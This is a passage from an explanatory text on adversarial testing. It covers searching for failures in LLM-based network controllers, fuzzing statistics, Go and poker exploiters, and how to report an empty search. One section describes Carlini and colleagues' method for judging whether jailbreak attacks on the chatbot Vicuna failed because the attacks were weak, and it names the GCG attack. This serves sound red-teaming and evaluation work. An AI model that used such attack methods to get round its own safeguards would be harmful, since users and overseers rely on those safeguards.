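*Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that use a language model to manage computer networks. One of them, LMTE, divides traffic among the paths of a large network. Its input is a table of how much data each site needs to send to each other site. An exact solver can calculate the most traffic the network could carry, so LMTE's error is a matter of degree rather than pass or fail. The error is the difference between the solver's result and LMTE's, as a share of the network's total capacity. On ordinary inputs, LMTE was more than 99.5% accurate.

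Their search tool, LENS, trains an agent that changes several entries in the input table at each step and receives the resulting error as its reward. These steps serve only to find one table that produces a large error, whereas in Go the adversary's moves are part of the failure because KataGo responds to each one.

Plain reinforcement learning stalled. It learned roughly which demands to raise and which to lower, but not by how much. Every step changed many demands, so improving one often made another worse. The reward was a single number, so it didn't show which demands had caused the error. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore split the search into stages.

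1. Run reinforcement learning on the whole input.
2. Take each entry of the best input found, replace it with several other valid values while keeping the rest fixed, and measure the average error.
3. Freeze the entries whose replacement lowers the error on average.
4. Continue the reinforcement learning on the remaining entries, and repeat until the stages run out.

Suppose the error is 20. If replacing one demand gives errors of 4, 5 and 6, that demand accounts for 15 of the 20 points, so LENS freezes it. If replacing another gives 19, 20 and 21, its value doesn't matter yet, so the agent can keep changing it. With the same amount of searching, working in stages found errors 50% to 1,000% larger than those found by plain reinforcement learning. However, LENS may freeze a value that would have to change to reach an even worse input.

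Computing each reward requires a call to the language model and a run of the exact solver. LENS saves time by measuring the error only at every second or fourth step and reusing earlier results. Measuring at every fourth step made the search 2.8 times faster, but the largest error it found was 13% smaller. LENS also moves every edited input to the nearest one that satisfies the operator's limits, such as a maximum demand, so the search can't score well with a table that no real network would produce.

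The simple methods in the comparison were random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing. Hill climbing keeps a change only if the error grows, while simulated annealing sometimes accepts a smaller error early on to escape dead ends.

| Target | Largest error LENS found | Compared with the best simple method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMTE, within the range of its training data | 15.4% of capacity | 2.8 times as large |
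| A language model that assigns jobs to GPUs | more than 100 units of throughput | 2.3 times as large |
| Teal, a traffic system without a language model | 9.4% of capacity | 2.2 times as large |
| Demand pinning, a hand-written traffic rule | equal to the proven maximum | 7.3 times as large |

Without limits on the traffic, LENS found a 57.5% error for LMTE. The largest error in the ordinary test set for the GPU system was 4 units, so testing on that set alone would have missed nearly all of the problem.

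Demand pinning is the most informative target because another tool, MetaOpt, can use a mathematical description of the rule to prove how large the error can get. LENS found an error that large using only the rule's outputs, though more slowly. The best result from random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing was about a seventh of that maximum. The same check isn't possible for the language models, so LENS's figures for them are lower limits on the worst-case error.

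Alizadeh and colleagues report the best of five runs for every method, which doesn't show how often one run of LENS would do as well. The GPU problem, where a job requests between 1 and 40 GPUs, is better evidence for discrete domains than the traffic problem, where demands can take any value in a range.

### The six methods compared

No study has run all six of the main methods against the same target, so the table compares what each method needs and what it can find, not how often it succeeds.

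| Method | Oracle needed | Access | Cost per trial | Failures it reaches | Failures it misses | What an empty result means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exhaustive enumeration | An exact answer for every input | Black-box, with repeatable outputs | One run of the target | Every failure on the list | Any failure outside the list | The target has no counterexample on the list |
| Random sampling and constructed inputs | An exact answer, a reference program or a consistency rule | Black-box | One run | Common failures, and rare ones the tester suspects | Rare failures nobody suspects | Failures are rare among inputs drawn this way, or the suspicion was wrong |
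| Evolutionary search | One that gives a graded score | Black-box, if the outputs are graded | One run, or two for a consistency rule | Failures that a series of small improvements leads to | Isolated failures whose neighbours score no worse | This score and these starting inputs led to no failure |
| Fuzzing | A crash, or a reference program | A program the tester can instrument | Often a few thousandths of a second | Failures in rarely used code | Wrong answers from code that earlier tests already ran | The code that ran survived these particular inputs |
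| Trained adversary | The result of a game, or another reward | Black-box at least; the target's probabilities help | A whole game | Failures that need a long plan | Flaws that are harder to learn than the first one found | This training run failed, and another might not |
| Language model | A check from outside the model | Black-box, but source code helps | One or more requests to the model | Failures that a well-read person might suspect | New kinds of failure, and perhaps the target's own blind spots | None of the model's ideas worked |

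The chess attacks and LENS don't fit into a single row of the table. The illegal-reply attack produces a long series of moves, as a trained adversary does, but needs no training. LENS trains an agent to find a single input with a graded error, a task normally done with evolutionary search.

### Choosing a search

The choice of method depends first on the number of inputs. If the tester can run the target on all of them, enumeration is the only method in the table guaranteed to find a counterexample if one exists. If not, random sampling is still worth running before anything more elaborate, because it takes little work and estimates how common failures are.

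The choice of method also depends on the length of the failing sequence. Sampling, evolutionary search and fuzzing all suit single inputs, such as a sum or a file. When the failure develops over many turns, the tester needs a strategy that responds to the target. If the tester can read the target's probabilities and a failure can appear at any turn, looking one move ahead may be enough, as it was for the chess models. One-move lookahead can't plan a trap that works only 50 moves later, so finding that kind of failure takes a trained adversary.

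Evolutionary search or a method like LENS suits a target whose errors vary in degree. If an output is either right or wrong, the tester can look for a substitute score that changes gradually, such as the probability of an illegal reply. A poor substitute can be worse than none, as it was in the wrong-board attack. If the tester has the target's source code, a language model that reads it may find counterexamples without a score.

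Finally, the tester should find out how often the target changes. If developers release a new version every week, much of an adversary's training would be obsolete before it finished. Sampling and fuzzing can start again on each version within hours, so for a target that changes often, the tester can run them on every release and train an adversary only against a version that will stay in use.

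## What may be concluded when a search finds nothing

A search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that the target is always correct, unless the tester tried every valid input or has an argument that covers them all. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can't establish that there are none.

A search that finds nothing still supports weaker claims about which counterexamples this kind of search, with this budget, would probably have found if they existed. These claims are easiest to work out for random sampling.

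### Zero failures in n random tests

As before, if a fraction p of the inputs are counterexamples, n independent random tests miss all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run would be surprising if this probability were, for example, 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

After a million clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in a million, or with 99% confidence that it is below 4.6 in a million. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one in 20 runs of a million tests would come out clean. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, which also depends on how likely a flaw seemed before the test.

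If the target fails on one input in a billion, a million tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so a clean run is almost no evidence that the flaw is absent. Ruling out a failure rate this high with 95% confidence takes about three billion clean tests. That is 50 minutes for a program that runs a million tests per second, and 95 years for a language model that answers one question per second. If users send the target a billion similar inputs a day, it will fail about once a day.

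Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is. The limit depends only on the number of patients, so a trial with 300 patients gives an upper limit of 1% on the rate of every side effect nobody had, including absurd ones.

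*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For a tester, this means asking what share of wrong outputs the oracle detects. If that share is d, the limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n). For example, if a fuzzer detects only crashes, and one wrong output in 50 comes with a crash, a million clean runs limit the rate of wrong outputs to 150 in a million instead of 3 in a million.

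The limit on the error rate also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. A billion random divisions on a flawed Pentium would produce no errors about 89% of the time, giving a limit of 3 errors per billion. But the same chip gets about one division in 400 wrong when the operands are whole numbers reduced by a millionth.

### When each test depends on the last

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent. Evolutionary search, fuzzing and trained adversaries break this assumption by design, because they use earlier results to choose the next input.

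In the earlier two-bit example, a search that accepts only improvements gets stuck at 00. After a million tries, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 3 in a million, but one input in four fails.

A guided search that finds nothing may be better evidence than a random one, since it may have tested far more of the dangerous inputs. But the number of tests doesn't show whether it did. A tester who wants the 3/n limit on the failure rate can use some of the tests for a separate random sample and judge the guided search by other means.

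### Counting what the search has seen only once

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows one such method from ecology. Ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme treats each test input as a caught insect and the path it takes through the program as its species. An input that crashes belongs to a different species from one that takes the same path without crashing.

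The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. It works because any of the n inputs could have come last, and the last input would have shown a new species only if no other input belonged to the same species. This is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, with AddressSanitizer as the oracle. It never crashed.

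| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of reachable paths already found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Time since AFL last found a new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

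AFL itself displays the last row, which would have misled the tester by suggesting that discoveries were becoming more frequent when they had become about ten times rarer.

According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), when a run has exposed no error, the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an error would count as a new species. But this limit is loose. If AFL's inputs had been independent, the 3/n rule would have given an upper limit on the crash rate of about 2 in 100 million after 24 hours, more than 30 times lower than the Good-Turing limit. The species count is more useful for showing whether the search is still finding anything new.

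Its predictions cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations, as Böhme points out. They can also be wrong for those inputs. The figures for 24 hours imply a total of about 5,200 reachable paths, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

One reason may be that coverage guidance changes the odds of a crash during the run. In the four-character program that crashes on BUG!, a fuzzer that changes one byte at a time can't cause a crash while its queue holds only AAAA. Once BUGA is in the queue, each mutation of it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of causing one. Counts from early in the run therefore reflect the odds with an earlier queue.

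In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in guided runs because of what they call *adaptive bias*. A tester who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level might need a run orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk falls to that level.

For unguided fuzzing, f₁/n is too high rather than too low if the tester counts pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input can run many pieces for the first time. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), a single input covers 23 pieces of code, so f₁/n is 23, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that ran at least one piece of code no other input ran, and divide that by n. In unguided 24-hour runs on eight programs,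 the median error of their estimate was a fifth of the median error of f₁/n. A version adapted to guided fuzzing also improved on earlier estimates.

Another proposal is to wait until the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, on the theory that guidance has little left to add by then. The libjpeg-turbo run hadn't reached that point after a day, with 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the theory on generated programs in which all code is reachable, so the right answer is known. The paper contains no results yet, so the reliability of all these estimates remains uncertain for guided fuzzing.

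Species can be kinds of exploit as well as paths. Suppose ten independent training runs against a Go program produce seven ring exploits, two gift exploits and one exploit of a new kind. One kind has appeared once in ten runs, so the chance that another run will find a new kind is about one in ten. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but it is more informative than reporting that the program lost.

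### What a larger budget buys

If a search finds nothing, the tester may want to run it for longer. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what this achieves, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug within a fixed time takes a multiple of the machines needed for the one before. They measured this by speeding up the clock in recorded runs, which assumes that machines cooperate perfectly, so more machines would be needed in practice.

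Suppose a program has one bug that affects one input in a million, another that affects one in 10 million, another that affects one in 100 million, and so on. To have a 95% chance of finding each bug, a random search needs ten times as many tests as it needed for the one before.

Böhme and Falk describe a hypothetical case in which Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 100 times as many for a month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. They estimate that an attacker who then uses 100 times as many machines again, 250 million in all, would find at most five more.

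If a search finds nothing, doubling its budget and still finding nothing adds little evidence, so a tester who wants a noticeably stronger claim needs to multiply the budget by ten or more. How quickly a fuzzer finds known bugs is also a poor guide to how quickly it would find unknown ones.

The effort required rises this way only if the search continues with the same method. A different method may find bugs that the original would take impractically long to find. Claude, for example, found such bugs in well-fuzzed libraries by attempting proofs.

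### What a failed exploiter shows

A trained adversary's results set a lower bound on the target's exploitability, even if the adversary loses most of its games. In games too large to calculate exploitability exactly, nobody knows how far above that bound the true value is.

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) state this limit explicitly in *Beyond Reasoning*. They trained an agent called Solly, by having it play against itself, on small versions of Liar's Poker, in which players hold hidden digits and bid on how often a digit appears across all hands. In the two-player game with three digits each, Solly won 48% of 100 hands against experienced human players, about as many as an equal opponent would.

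They then froze Solly and trained a separate network to beat it for a million steps. This exploiter won 56% of 1,000 hands, a gain of about 0.12 units per hand. Dewey and colleagues describe such results as a lower bound, because an optimal exploiter might do better.

In the three-player game, exploiters gained about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against much later versions. The most a player could gain is 2. Dewey and colleagues conclude that Solly became harder to exploit, which is plausible, but the remaining flaws might only have become harder for this exploiter to learn. In that case, a perfect exploiter would still win more.

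An exploiter with hidden layers four times as large, trained on larger batches, did no better than the original. This makes the network's size an unlikely cause of missed exploits, but the training method and the number of steps could still matter, as they did for the adversaries in Go.

Computing the exact best response for the smallest game would be a stronger check. This is probably feasible, since each player in the two-player version has only 27 possible hands. It would show how much of Solly's weakness the trained exploiter found, which would make the exploiter's scores in the larger games easier to interpret.

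A tester who trains several exploiters should report the best one, since each gives a lower limit on how exploitable the target is. The best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so the tester should report that exploiter's score on a fresh set of games. Even a very successful exploiter doesn't show that the target has only one flaw, because an easy flaw can hide others.

### Measuring the strength of a search

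An empty result is stronger evidence that a target has no flaws if the search usually finds flaws that exist. The tester can measure how often it does by running it on targets with known flaws.

*Magma* (2020), the best-known collection of such targets for fuzzers, puts real bugs from old reports back into recent versions of widely used programs and adds a small check beside each one. The check records when an input *reaches* the bug (the faulty line runs) and when it *triggers* the bug (the conditions for a fault are met). The fuzzer *detects* the bug only if it also notices that something went wrong. In the earlier program with a 100-byte buffer, any input reaches the faulty copying code, but only an input of 101 bytes or more triggers the bug.

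In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on the current version of Magma, which has 127 bugs in nine programs. AFL++, a successor to AFL, triggered 40 bugs, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. Together they triggered 43, only three more than AFL++ alone. They reached the faulty lines of another 34 bugs without triggering them and never reached the other 50.

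These rates show how far an empty search should change the tester's mind. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the target has a flaw of the planted kind, and let s be the share of planted flaws that the search finds. After an empty search, the probability falls to

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

The table starts from q = 50%.

| Search | Share of planted flaws triggered | Probability of a flaw after an empty search |
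| --- | --- | --- |
| libFuzzer, 24 hours | 8% | 48% |
| AFL++, 24 hours | 31% | 41% |
| All three fuzzers, 24 hours | 34% | 40% |
| A search that finds 95% of planted flaws | 95% | 5% |

If libFuzzer runs for a day and finds no bugs, that should barely change the tester's opinion about whether bugs remain. The fuzzers' measured success rates may be too high, because the planted bugs are ones that somebody has already found, and unknown bugs are probably harder to find. The rates could also be too low if some of the planted bugs can no longer be triggered in the newer code they were moved into.

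Another way to get a target with a known flaw is to use an old version of a system. A tester with a new way of training adversaries could try it against KataGo's 2022 network and see whether it finds the ring trick without help. This wouldn't work if the search used a language model trained on articles about the trick, so testing that model requires a flaw that became public after its training data ended.

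Brute force can also establish that a counterexample exists. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used this to find out whether two attacks had mostly failed to make the chatbot Vicuna produce toxic text because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were weak.

They built test cases on GPT-2, a small older model, as follows.

1. Take a short phrase, such as "Barack".
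2. Put many different token sequences in front of it, every possible one if there are few enough and a million random ones otherwise, and record the token that the model produces next.
3. Pick a token that the model produces very rarely, about once in a million sequences. After "Barack" the model nearly always continues with "Obama", but a sequence that opens a square bracket can make it close the bracket instead.
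4. Ask the attack to find any sequence that produces the rare token.

Every test case certainly has a solution, so any failure is due to the attack. The stronger attack solved 11.1% of the cases, or 30.6% with ten times as many tokens. The weaker one solved 3.1%, or 9.5% with the extra tokens. Their failure against Vicuna was therefore almost no evidence that Vicuna was robust. Carlini and colleagues predicted that better attacks on text would succeed, and Zou and colleagues' Greedy Coordinate Gradient appeared the same year.

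Leela's chess endings allow a similar test, because the tablebases give a complete list of its mistakes. A tester could count how many of these mistakes an evolutionary search finds before using the same search on endings too large to enumerate.

When a search depends on chance, a single run is only one sample of its possible outcomes. If k independent runs all fail, with 95% confidence the chance that a run succeeds is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is 63% after three failed runs, 45% after five and 26% after ten. Three failed training runs are therefore compatible with a method that succeeds more than half the time. Using different starting points helps, but every run will still miss the counterexamples that the method cannot find.

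Finally, the tester can plot success on known flaws against the search budget, preferably on an axis where each step doubles the budget. If the curve is rising steeply at the budget used on the real target, a slightly longer search might well have found something. If it is flat, more of the same search would probably add little, though the ring adversary's long stall before a sudden improvement shows that a flat curve can start rising again.

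### How to report an empty search

A useful report of an empty search should describe everything the result depends on. That includes the target and its settings, the valid inputs, the oracle, the tester's access and the search budget. It should also include the calibration, meaning how the same search did on known flaws. For an imaginary Go program, the report might read:

> We tested the March version of the network, playing with 4,096 visits per move. A valid input was any legal way of playing a full game from an empty 19 × 19 board, with either colour. We scored games by the computer rules used in the network's training. We could run the target's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. We trained five adversaries from different random weights, each for 500 GPU-days, or 2% of the computation used to train the target. Each adversary played 1,000 test games and won none. When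 we used the same procedure and budget against a network known to have the ring flaw, three of five adversaries won more than half their games.

The table shows which claims this result would support.

| Claim | Support from the result |
| --- | --- |
| Each of these adversaries wins fewer than 0.3% of its games against this target | Good, at 95% confidence, if the games are independent |
| Another run of the same procedure would fail too | Weak, since five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45% |
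| The target has no flaw as easy to find as the ring flaw | Moderate at best |
| The target is safe with 128 visits per move | None, because the adversaries never played it at that setting |
| A person with a good idea couldn't beat the target | None, because nobody tried |
| The target has no exploitable flaw | None |

The rating "moderate at best" in the third row comes from the calibration. If each run has a 60% chance of finding a flaw like the ring flaw, all five runs would miss it only 1% of the time. But three successes in five calibration runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 19%, and then all five runs would miss it 35% of the time. Twenty calibration runs instead of five would narrow this range, but they would take another 7,500 GPU-days. A tester without that much computation can report the range from 1% to 35%.

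A short report is enough for the addition program: "Version 2 gave the correct sum for a million pairs of 20-digit numbers, drawn uniformly at random and checked with exact arithmetic." This supports a failure rate below 3 in a million for such pairs. It doesn't show that the program handles very long carries, which random pairs probably wouldn't produce.
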